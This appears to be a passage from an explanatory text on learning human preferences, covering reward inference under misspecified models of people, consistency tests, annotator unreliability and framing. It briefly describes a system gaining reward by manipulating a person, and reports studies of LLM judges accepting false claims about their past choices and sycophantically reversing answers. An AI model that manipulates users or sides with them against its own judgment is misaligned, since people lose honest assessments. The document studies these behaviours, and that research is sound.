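The anti-rational explanation is also about as short as the rational one, because it only adds two minus signs. So we can't use simplicity to decide whether the chess player wants to win or lose. This assumes a programming language that can express such basic operations briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is a single character, but only if they already knew which explanation was correct.

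Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the correct explanation is probably longer than the silly ones, because it must specify how much of each action reflects what the person wants and how much is a mistake. In experiments on anchoring, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The policy contains only the prices they offered. A full explanation would also have to include what the goods were worth to them and why the digits seem to matter more for chocolate than for wine. People disagree about such judgments, and some change their minds about which choices are rational after hearing an argument. This makes it plausible that the correct explanation needs extra information, but they leave the claim as a conjecture. Even if the conjecture is false, we can't use simplicity to choose between R and −R.

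Regret is the reward a system loses by following its own policy instead of the best one for the person's true reward, and it can be large. Suppose a household robot's policies have scores ranging from −10 to 10 under R, and every score changes sign under −R. A policy that scores x under R loses 10 − x if R is correct and 10 + x if −R is correct. The two losses add up to 20, so at least one of them is 10 or more, which is half the largest possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result from Tom Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy, some reward function gives it at least half the worst possible regret. This worst-case result doesn't predict how badly real systems will do, but without further assumptions, observing the person can't improve the guarantee.

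A system that can influence people may also have an incentive to manipulate them. Suppose it assigns 90% probability to Ben's ordinary reward and 10% to the possibility that he truly wants whatever he pursues after being manipulated. Leaving him alone yields 10 in either case. Manipulating him into pursuing something easy to obtain yields 50 if the unlikely possibility is correct and 8 if it isn't, for an average of 12.2, so manipulation has the higher expected reward. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that such manipulation is more likely when people are not fully rational, because a system can then also gain by taking decisions away from them.

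### What could rule out the wrong explanations

One reply is to measure simplicity differently. Counting the time a program takes to run doesn't help, because the indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help either, because one of the silly explanations has the simplest possible reward and another has a very simple planner. Some people have suggested that the planner and the reward should be about equally complex, but we could satisfy that rule by using the indifferent explanation in half of all situations and the greedy one in the rest.

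Another reply is to look for evidence other than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house and calls. She may want money and think that her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and infer from his confidence that he has the better hand. If we could read her mind as a computer program, we might find that the Alice who wants money calculates the odds from the cards, while the Alice who wants to flatter Bob calculates them from his manner. But this works only if a variable labelled "probability of winning" stands for that probability. In a human brain, we would have to establish what each part represents before drawing conclusions about Alice's goals.

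If we ask her what she wants, her answer is just one more action in this framework. An anti-rational planner that wants to lose would also say that it wants to win. Her answer counts as evidence only if we assume that she usually tries to tell the truth and knows what she wants.

People do seem to work out one another's goals, and they often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which they didn't learn from observation alone. Psychology could supply some of these. For example, we might treat biases as sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited time and memory, and then infer which goals those shortcuts serve. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this is extremely difficult in practice. It also wrongly assumes that human goals are roughly those of evolution.

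A prior over planners is more practical. Developers can start by treating planners close to noisy rationality as the most probable, then update on the data, as some algorithms that infer biases and rewards together do. This rules out the chess player who wants to lose. Even the weak assumption that people get more of what they want than they would by acting at random excludes the anti-rational and indifferent explanations, but not the greedy one, in which the chess player values each of her moves for its own sake and always gets what she wants. Excluding the greedy explanation also requires an assumption about rewards, such as that people mostly care about a few kinds of outcome.

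The argument therefore shows that no amount of data can reveal people's preferences without some assumptions about people. It is much weaker evidence that reasonable assumptions will fail. Inference is harder when two plausible planners imply different rewards for the same behaviour. If Ben rarely jogs, he may care little about exercise, or he may care a great deal but give in to the television each evening.

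### What a wrong model of the person costs

Suppose Ben's reward is −0.8 for jogging and 2 for good sleep, but he is short-sighted and acts with γ at 0.3. Good sleep then adds only 0.6 to the Q of jogging, which leaves it 0.2 below television's, and he jogs 45% of the time. An observer who knows his reward for jogging but assumes that γ is 0.9 will conclude that his reward for good sleep is only 0.67. If she uses this figure to plan Ben's evenings with γ at 0.9, she will recommend television, whereas with the true rewards she would recommend jogging.

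A mistake about β would have done less damage, because it changes only the scale of the rewards the observer infers and leaves the best plan the same. The kind of mistake she makes about Ben can therefore matter more than its size. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) address this issue in general.

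Even a correct model of a person's short-sightedness may not be enough to infer their reward from behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) considers people who do not discount each further step by the same factor. It constructs pairs of rewards that lead such a person to behave identically but have different optimal policies under a constant γ. A system that plans with a constant γ therefore cannot determine which policy to follow, however much of the person's behaviour it observes.

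Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested how several biases affect reward inference. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward, so there is nothing to check the inferred reward against. The simulated people could, for example, be short-sighted, too optimistic, wrong about how much control they had, or unusually averse to losses. In one set of tests, they acted in 20 randomly generated environments, each with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The learner observed up to 30 actions and exactly updated the probability of each reward function. The tests scored it by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the final probability it gave to the true reward.

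When the learner treated biased people as noisily rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior, because the wrong model can make it confident in a wrong reward. Its loss is 4.16 if it gives all 64 rewards equal probability, but 4.6 if it becomes nearly certain of a wrong reward and leaves only 1% for the true one. In another test, a short-sighted person on a grid walked to a small nearby reward because a larger one lay beyond her planning horizon. The learner assumed that she had considered both, and so concluded that the nearby reward could not be much smaller than the distant one.

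An approximate model of the person's bias often avoided much of this damage. In many cases, a learner given the type of bias but not its strength did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. A learner that correctly modelled the person as short-sighted, but used the wrong formula for short-sightedness, often did better too.

Chan and colleagues also found that biased people can reveal more about their rewards than rational ones, provided that the learner has the right model of them. With 30 actions to learn from, this happened at one or more strengths of every bias they tried except the one based on loss aversion. Noise can help, for example, because we can tell how much better one option is only if the person sometimes picks the other, as with Ana's tea and coffee.

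Short-sightedness can have the same effect. In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into a lane between two slower cars, and the learner inferred how much the driver cared about speed. The learner was given the number of steps ahead that the driver planned. Guessing uniformly among the four possible rewards gives a log loss of 1.386. A second method estimated a single reward function, which Chan and colleagues compared with the true one using cosine similarity. A score of 1 means that the features have the right relative weights.

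| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward, so the learner could infer almost nothing about it. More short-sighted drivers merged if they cared little about speed and went off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. A loss of 0.690 is about what the learner would get by narrowing four possibilities to two. The driver who goes off the road is more informative only if the learner has an exact model of how short-sighted she is, and nobody has such a model for real people.

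These errors came from large differences between the person and the model. Hong and colleagues first show that small differences can also cause large errors. For tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, they prove that for any dataset and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. The squared error exceeds half the largest possible squared distance between two rewards. Real people are unlikely to resemble the person constructed in the proof, whose behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions that appear in the data. For example, she might be a billion times more likely than the model predicts to turn the wheel by precisely the observed angle, but only if she has one particular kind of reward.

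Their second answer is more encouraging. Suppose that raising the reward for an option never makes a person less likely to choose it. A stronger version of this condition, strong log-concavity, gives

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

where c measures how sharply the behaviour distinguishes one reward from another. The error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Halving it halves the bound. But Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that breaks the condition, and where behaviour says little about the reward, c is small and the bound is loose.

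There is also an upper bound on how much a wrong discount factor γ can add to the model's error, measured as a divergence, but it can be too loose to be useful. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, a true γ of 0.9 and an assumed γ of 0.99, the bound is 720. For comparison, a model that gives only a 1% chance to an action a person always takes has a divergence of 4.6.

The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In three grid worlds and three versions of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, Hong and colleagues gradually increased the bias of simulated players. The error in the inferred reward grew with the error in the learner's model of the players, without sudden jumps. The researchers then collected games from 10 real people, who tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. They trained a program to imitate these people and used it to improve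 the learner's model in stages. The inferred reward became more accurate as the model got closer to the imitation.

In each experiment, the learner had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, and the researchers assumed that unlimited data would determine it. They also measured the error in the reward itself, and they point out that a small error can lead to very bad behaviour in some new environments. Their results are compatible with those of Chan and colleagues. Improving an already good model seems worthwhile, but noisy rationality may be a poor model to begin with when people are strongly short-sighted.

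### People who are still learning

Most IRL methods also assume that people already know what they like and how to get it. Someone who has just joined a film service may try several genres before she finds out that she prefers thrillers. If we treat her early choices as settled preferences, we will underestimate how much she likes thrillers.

Suppose she watches thrillers half the time on her first 100 evenings and 73% of the time after that. With β at 1, we infer from her settled choices that thrillers are worth 1 more than the alternative. If we pool her first 200 evenings, we get a difference of only 0.47. Pooling 1,000 evenings gives 0.88, because the early exploration makes up less of the data.

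In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) work out what an observer can learn from someone who is still learning which choices are best. The learner sees the reward for each of her choices, but the observer sees only the choices. They first assume that she improves enough for her average loss, compared with always making the best choice, to shrink towards zero. The observer can then do nearly as well as she does by assuming that her latest choice is the best one. If rewards are between 0 and 1, his total loss is at most 1 more than hers.

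If an observer assumes that a person always chooses the best option, he can't reliably learn how much she likes the others. Someone who orders the same dish every day may like only that dish, or she may like everything on the menu equally. Her orders are the same in both cases, so the observer will make the same estimate in both. That estimate will be wrong in at least one case, however long he watches. This is a problem for a recommender when her usual dish is sold out.

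The observer can do better if the learner is noisily rational and her estimates of the rewards approach the true ones. He counts how often she picks each option and infers the rewards from those frequencies. If her total error grows with the square root of the number of choices, his grows only slightly faster. With 100 times as many choices, his average error therefore falls to roughly a tenth. The guarantee is weaker when she rarely picks some options, because he has little evidence about them.

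Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved these results mathematically and did not test them on people. They also acknowledge that noisy rationality is not a realistic account of human limitations, because it requires the learner's estimates to become perfect eventually. Hong and colleagues included players who were still learning in their Lunar Lander tests, and again found that the inferred reward improved as the players' behaviour came closer to the assumed model. But those players were simulated, and the landing pad stayed in the same place as they practised, whereas a person's preferences may change with experience. If watching thrillers makes someone like them more, her early choices may have accurately reflected what she wanted then.

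## Testing whether a person's answers are consistent

A person's preferences may change while we are recording them, or she may not have had any before we asked. We can look for signs of this by comparing her answers with one another, even if we don't know what she truly wants. One test is to repeat a question and see whether her answer changes. Another is to ask her to choose between several pairs of options and look for cycles, in which she picks A over B, B over C and C over A.

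### Cycles

Suppose we ask Ana to compare each pair among three answers once. If she clicks at random, two of the eight equally likely sets of results are cycles, so her choices look transitive 75% of the time. We therefore have to ask about each pair many times. All the choices must also come from her, because a majority vote among several people can produce a cycle even when each person's preferences are transitive.

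Now suppose Ana compares each pair 100 times and chooses A over B 70 times, B over C 70 times and C over A 70 times. Each answer wins 100 of its 200 comparisons, 70 against one rival and 30 against the other. Because every pair has the same number of trials, the Bradley–Terry fit depends only on total wins, so it gives all three answers the same utility and predicts 50% for each pair. It would give the same utilities to someone who was indifferent between the answers, even though Ana has a strong tendency on every pair.

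The model fits the data poorly, with every residual at 20 percentage points. Pearson's chi-squared is 48 with one degree of freedom, and a value that large would almost never occur if the model were right. The model's average loss is 0.693, the same as for guessing, while predicting the exact frequencies would give 0.611.

### GARP

Economists look for cycles in what people buy. A shopper who spends $10 on a basket of goods could have bought any basket that cost $10 or less, so one purchase counts as many comparisons. Write xₜ for the basket she buys at prices pₜ, and pₜ·x for the cost of basket x at those prices. Her basket xₜ is directly revealed preferred to another basket xₛ if

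pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·xₛ

We can link such comparisons into chains. If basket 1 is directly revealed preferred to basket 2, and basket 2 to basket 3, then basket 1 is revealed preferred to basket 3. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which the economist Hal Varian formulated in 1982, requires that if one basket is revealed preferred to another, the shopper never buys the second when the first would have cost strictly less. Varian built on a theorem published by Sydney Afriat in 1967, which implies that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function that rises with the quantity of every good could explain them all.

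Suppose Ana buys tea and coffee in two different weeks:

| | Tea price | Coffee price | Her basket | Its cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 teas, 4 coffees | $10 | $8 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 teas, 2 coffees | $10 | $8 |

Each week she passes over the other basket although it is $2 cheaper, so she violates GARP.

Afriat also proposed a way to measure how serious a violation is. We count a basket as rejected only if it would have cost no more than a fraction e of what the person spent, and find the largest e at which the purchases satisfy GARP. For Ana this is 0.8, so her purchases are consistent if we allow her to waste up to 20% of her budget. We could instead count how many purchases we would have to discard to remove every violation, which is one for Ana, or calculate what a dealer might earn from her, as with the stamp collector.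 The dealer could buy each basket for $8 in the week she passes it over and sell it to her for $10 in the week she wants it.

Passing the test may mean little, because some budgets make it impossible to fail. If Ana's income doubles, prices stay the same and she spends everything both times, she can't violate GARP whatever she buys. Researchers therefore compare people's scores with those of simulated shoppers who choose at random. When people choose between two chatbot answers, there are no prices, and GARP amounts to the ordinary rule against cycles.

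### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) looked for conditions that reliably produce cycles. One of his examples is an employer who cares most about applicants' intelligence but knows that IQ scores are imprecise. If two scores differ by more than 3 points, she chooses the applicant with the higher score. Otherwise, she chooses the one with more experience. Suppose three applicants score 120, 122 and 124, and experience decreases as the score rises. She prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, but the third to the first.

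Tversky designed five gambles on the same principle. Gamble a offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00, and each later gamble added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize, down to gamble e with an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Cards showed the prize as a number but the chance as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in chance hard to see. He expected people to compare neighbouring gambles by their prizes and those further apart in the sequence by their chances.

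He screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight whose choices suggested this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose between every pair of options 20 times. The first student picked a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but picked e over a 85% of the time.

Tversky tested a condition called weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that someone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time. He rejected this condition for five of the eight students at the 5% significance level. One student described his rule accurately in a later interview, but doubted that it would make his choices intransitive. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their own preferences were transitive.

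The experiment doesn't measure how common cycles are, because Tversky chose the gambles and the students to produce them. He also showed that the results depend on how much the gambles differ. Among 36 other students, 13 met his screening criterion with the original gambles, 6 when he doubled the differences in the chance of winning, and 8 when he reduced the differences between prizes.

### Cyclic choices without cyclic preferences

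Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that cyclic choices need not come from cyclic preferences. They describe a student who lets his adviser pick where they meet. She chooses the alumni center over the library two-thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two-thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two-thirds of the time. But she always chooses the place nearest to where she has just taught:

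| Day | Her ranking |
|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni center, library, coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library, coffee shop, alumni center |
| Friday | Coffee shop, alumni center, library |

Her ranking is transitive on each day. A Bradley–Terry fit would give the three places equal utility, although she is never indifferent between them. The student lacks information about where she teaches.

Regenwetter and colleagues generalise this to a mixture model, in which a person always has some transitive ranking but it can vary from one choice to the next. A single ranking can agree with at most two of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Averaging over rankings therefore gives

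P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

This is one form of the triangle inequality. The adviser's probabilities add up to exactly 2, so they only just satisfy it. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, a 2022 study, notes that with up to five options, a set of choice probabilities fits the mixture model if and only if every group of three options satisfies the triangle inequalities.

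The three probabilities in Ana's 70% cycle add up to 2.1. A mixture of rankings can't give a total above 2, so it couldn't explain her answers if those were her exact probabilities. But with 100 trials per pair, 2.1 is only about 1.2 standard errors above the limit, and we would need about 180 trials per pair to reject the mixture model at the 5% level. With the same data, we can overwhelmingly reject a single Bradley–Terry scale, so a poor fit to that model is not evidence that someone's preferences are cyclic.

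The triangle inequality can also fail when weak stochastic transitivity holds. A second adviser in the story picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%. His total is 2.1, the same as the first adviser's, although he looks more rational. If he had a transitive ranking at every moment, he would have to pick A over C at least 80% of the time.

Regenwetter and colleagues re-examined Tversky's results and more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They conclude that violations of the triangle inequalities are about as common as chance alone would produce in tests at the 5% level. For example, the largest total for any three gambles from Tversky's first student is 2.15. This exceeds the limit of 2 by only about one standard error, which is roughly 0.16 with 20 choices per pair.

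Some researchers criticise the practice of measuring inconsistency by counting cycles. Someone might prefer larger numbers to smaller ones, from 0 to 101, with a single exception. If she prefers 0 to 2, her preferences contain one cycle of three numbers. If she prefers 0 to 101 instead, they contain 100 such cycles. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* nevertheless recommends reporting an "intransitivity ratio" alongside any ranking built from pairs. The ratio is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't measure how far someone is from having a consistent order.

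The mixture model allows a person to change her mind completely between questions, so it keeps preferences transitive by giving up the stable utilities that preference learning usually assumes. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011), a comment on the paper, describes how the model also treats each choice as a fresh draw from the person's possible rankings. That would be wrong for the adviser if she made several choices on the same day, since they would all follow one ranking.

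Researchers still disagree about how often real cycles occur. Several later attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment found few people who followed his rule. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and fitted a model in which people compare gambles one feature at a time. The model described most individuals well, and many of them violated weak stochastic transitivity in ways it predicts.

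In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2016) accounted for random but transitive choice and still found that a cycle could be the most common pattern. They based their lotteries on a mathematical paradox. Suppose three lotteries each pay one of three prizes with equal chance: $2, $4 or $9 in the first, $1, $6 or $8 in the second, and $3, $5 or $7 in the third. All three pay $5 on average. But the first has a 5/9 chance of paying more than the second, as does the second against the third and the third against the first. Anyone who picks the lottery that is more likely to pay more from each pair will therefore choose in a cycle.

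### Asking the same question again

The simpler test is to ask the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers asked people to compare pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on stored memories about the user and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They favored the same answer in 51 (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

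This puts a limit on how well any model can predict such answers. Suppose Ana chooses the first answer in a pair with probability p, and her two responses are independent. She picks the same side both times with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If a person chooses between the same two options twice, and each time independently picks the first with probability p, she gives the same answer both times with probability p² + (1 − p)². If this equals 0.68, p must be 0.8 or 0.2, because 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Even someone who knew p could do no better than always predict her more likely choice, which would be right 80% of the time.

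The 80% limit assumes that she is equally sure about every pair. She would also agree with herself 68% of the time if she were certain about 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin for the rest. The best possible predictor would then be right only 68% of the time. If her certainty varied across pairs in some other way, the limit would fall between 68% and 80%.

| First judgment | Same side again | Agreement | Limit on accuracy |
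|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 74–85% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 59–71% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 68–80% |

The researchers trained a reward model that predicted strong preferences with 72.8% accuracy, compared with 58.1% for a language model asked to judge the same pairs. They describe their result as approaching the 73.9% agreement rate, but that rate is a lower bound on the best accuracy any model could achieve. If people were about equally sure of all their strong preferences, a better model could be about 12 percentage points more accurate than theirs.

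With only 75 comparisons, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between 57% and 79%, which would put the upper limit on accuracy between 69% and 88%. The difference between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance. Some of the disagreements may not have been reversals, because participants could answer "about the same" the second time, which could not count as agreement. The 68% agreement rate overstates how reliable each answer was if people remembered their first answers and repeated them, and understates it if their needs changed over the three days.

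The limit applies to predicting single answers, and we can still learn utilities accurately from unreliable answers. If Ana picks the option she prefers 80% of the time, the majority of five independent answers will favor it 94% of the time.

### Answers from people with no opinion

People may also answer questions they have no opinion about, giving what survey researchers call non-attitudes. In a 1964 study, Philip Converse found that many people answered the same political questions almost at random when asked again months later. In *Position* (ICML 2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues trace the idea of non-attitudes to this study and argue that something similar happens when annotators judge chatbots, especially on questions about values.

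They used two datasets in which people gave scores on a scale of about 100 points. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot. The researchers looked for cases where one annotator had scored very similar items at least 15 points apart, which is about one standard deviation of such differences. They found 44 cases in PRISM where the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were all identical, and sorted them into four kinds:

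| Kind of response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: she has no preference | 25 | A routine greeting, scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: she forms it while answering | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: she misreads or misunderstands the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 |
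| Genuine preference that is not yet settled | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good, scored 63 and 85 |

Each kind of inconsistency calls for a different response. A developer might discard non-attitudes, but if a person approves of the neutral reply when she values balance and disapproves when she values directness, her answers are evidence of what she cares about.

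The researchers selected all 44 cases in the table for being inconsistent, so the 57% classified as non-attitudes is a share of those cases, not of all annotations. They also judged each case partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about such content. That makes it unsurprising that they classified all 18 cases involving greetings and other generic exchanges as non-attitudes. An annotator who gave the same greeting different scores may also have been comparing it with something else she had just read.

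It is hard to tell how common inconsistency is in the full datasets. In their main results, Ghafouri and colleagues report it for 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM (20%). A robustness check in the appendix, with the same similarity threshold, gives 24,138 of 43,933 (55%). For PluriHarms the figure is 36%, but this includes pairs of requests that differ in substance, which an annotator may have had good reason to score differently.

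Seven pairs of requests in PluriHarms were similar enough to test how wording affected annotators' scores. In the three pairs that seemed equivalent, an annotator's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. In the other four pairs, one request seemed clearly worse, but annotators scored it more than 15 points lower than the milder one in 7.9% of comparisons.

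Ghafouri and colleagues take the large differences within equivalent pairs as signs of constructed preferences, as in classic framing experiments where people choose differently depending on whether they are told survival rates or death rates. The average scores suggest that wording explains only some of these differences. The two reactor requests averaged 80 and 65, so wording may explain most of the difference in that pair. Two requests about finding security flaws in an app averaged 48 and 49, yet 22% of annotators scored them more than 30 points apart. A consistent effect of wording should have shifted the average. Nobody in PluriHarms scored an identical request twice, so we can't tell how much these scores would have varied without a change in wording.

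They found that, for 18.6% of prompts, removing the more inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on whether the request is harmful. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. If these results are right, including inconsistent annotators makes the combined verdicts more permissive as well as noisier.

However, the researchers used "inconsistent" in a different sense. They sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variance of each annotator's scores within a theme by the variance expected for a random selection of that annotator's scores. A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the annotator was confused. Someone who scores five privacy requests 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 because each is worse than the last has a higher variance than someone who gives all five 100. This could explain part of the link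 with permissiveness, because scores vary little when an annotator rates nearly everything in a harmful theme close to 100.

In simulations with five annotators per prompt, verdicts changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of annotators took part and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. Ghafouri and colleagues also don't explain how they got the 18.6% from these counts. Removing any half of the annotators would change some close verdicts. Most annotators varied less within a theme than random selection would predict, so their scores were meaningful. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train reward models on the filtered data, and they say it is an open question whether filtering would improve them.

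Consistency tests also miss some problems, such as an annotator misunderstanding the question. If the developer wants to know whether answers are useful but an annotator thinks "helpful" means "informative", she may still give the same scores each time the question is repeated.

### Choices swapped without notice

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and often gave detailed reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness. In later experiments on moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes made to their answers.

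Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the method to chatbot answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers. On four trials, the next page showed the answer they had rejected under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and they had to explain why it was better. They reported 18 of the 200 swaps (9%).

In 34.5% of all swapped trials, the person's explanation matched the answer they had originally chosen, even though it was no longer on the screen. Many people therefore seem to have remembered something about their original choice. They may have assumed that the page was faulty, or answered without reading it again. The explanation matched the substituted answer in 21% of swapped trials, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match either, such as "Good response. I like it". Forty percent of people showed some awareness of the swaps during the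 task or in a questionnaire afterwards.

The swaps are little evidence about the original choices. In a normal project, the system records the annotator's choice before anyone asks her to explain it, and nobody swaps the answers. She could choose according to a stable preference and still fail to notice a swap a moment later. Testing whether her choice was stable would require offering her the same pair again, which Wu leaves for future work. The experiment does show that asking annotators to justify their labels is a poor way to find mistakes, because some will defend whatever label they see.

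The swap may matter more for later choices. According to Wu, follow-up experiments by Johansson, Hall and their colleagues found that people who accepted a swapped face tended to favor it afterwards, and that reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. A platform that shows annotators their earlier labels incorrectly could therefore influence their next ones.

Wu also tested 15 language models as replacements for human judges. When he calmly and falsely told a model that it had chosen the other answer, nine models accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. The models could look up their earlier choices in the conversation, so their task was much easier than the one people faced. When the conversation contained the earlier choice but no reasoning, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often. One of them, DeepSeek-R1,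 went from 1.5% to 51.7%.

In another condition, Wu correctly reminded the models what they had chosen but said he thought the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider. The median model changed its answer 91.4% of the time. This tendency to side with the user is called sycophancy. Changing one's mind about a close comparison can be reasonable, but a judge that does so this often will give labels that depend heavily on what the user says.

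### Training on corrupted labels

Wu's last experiments tested how wrong labels affect a reward model's accuracy. He took 160,800 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset, reversed up to half of the labels at random, and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The smaller model's accuracy on unaltered test data fell by only 0.9 percentage points when he reversed 10% of the labels, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%.

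Randomly reversing a minority of preference labels should shrink the fitted utility differences but barely change accuracy. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 80% of the time and we reverse 30% of the labels. A then wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%, of comparisons. The fitted utility difference falls from 1.39 to 0.49, but A still has the higher utility, and accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. In Wu's experiments, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers halved when he reversed about 16% of labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

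If all the gaps shrank by the same factor, a developer could compensate by increasing the optimisation strength λ. To see whether the models had also become worse at choosing good answers, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and selected the one each reward model scored highest, which depends only on the order of the scores. The more labels he had reversed, the less the selected answers improved on random ones, as scored by a reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels reversed, there was inevitably no improvement, because such labels contain no information. But each corrupted model's own scores for the selected answers still rose as the number of answers to choose from increased, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

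The effect of wrong labels also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps, the models lost almost all of what they had learned. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less damage. He suggests that people are most likely to miss swaps when their preferences are weak, but he found this pattern in language models and did not test it in people. The 91% of swaps that people failed to report is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong in real data.

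Wu could detect even 10% corruption by comparing several models trained on the altered labels with several trained on the originals. Developers don't usually have a clean set of labels to compare with, but they can repeat questions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a project that costs $5,000. With 20 repeats, an annotator's agreement rate has a standard error of about 10 points, which is barely enough to distinguish someone who agrees with herself 68% of the time from someone who clicks at random. Over all 500 repeats, the standard error is about 2 points, so the developer can measure the reliability of the dataset much more precisely than that of any one annotator.

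## Testing whether wording and options change the answer

Someone who gives the same answer each time we repeat a question may still be reacting to how we asked it. To find out, we have to change something that shouldn't matter, for example by describing the same options in other words, asking for a price or a rating instead of a choice, or adding an option that nobody wants. If most people's answers move in the same direction, the shift is a bias rather than random error.

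### The same outcomes in different words

In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme under which "200 people will be saved" and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group chose between a programme under which "400 people will die" and a gamble with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The outcomes are the same in both versions.

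| Wording | Chose the certain option | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 22% | 78% |

A Bradley–Terry fit with β set to 1 would put the certain option's utility 0.94 above the gamble's in the first group and 1.27 below it in the second. If we pooled equal numbers of answers from each group, the certain option would be chosen 47% of the time and the utility difference would shrink to 0.12. We would conclude from the pooled fit that people hardly care which programme they get, although each group had a clear favorite.

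Kahneman and Tversky had already proposed an explanation, prospect theory, in 1979. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which the wording can move. Each further gain adds less value than the one before, and each further loss hurts less than the one before. A simple value function with these properties is

v(x) = √x for a gain of x, and v(−x) = −2√x for a loss of x

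If we count lives saved as gains, saving 200 people for certain is worth 14.1 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2, so the certain option is better. If we count deaths as losses, 400 certain deaths are worth −40 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is worth −32.7, so the gamble is better.

The 2 in the formula represents loss aversion, the tendency for losses to count more than gains of the same size. It doubles the value of both options in the second version of the disease problem, so it isn't needed to explain that result, but it matters when one option mixes gains and losses. For example, a coin toss that wins $150 or loses $100 is favorable on average, but its value here is half of 12.2 minus half of 20, or −3.9, so a person with this value function would refuse it. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated a gentler curve, with a power of 0.88 instead of the square root,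 and a loss factor of 2.25. In their theory, people also overweight small probabilities.

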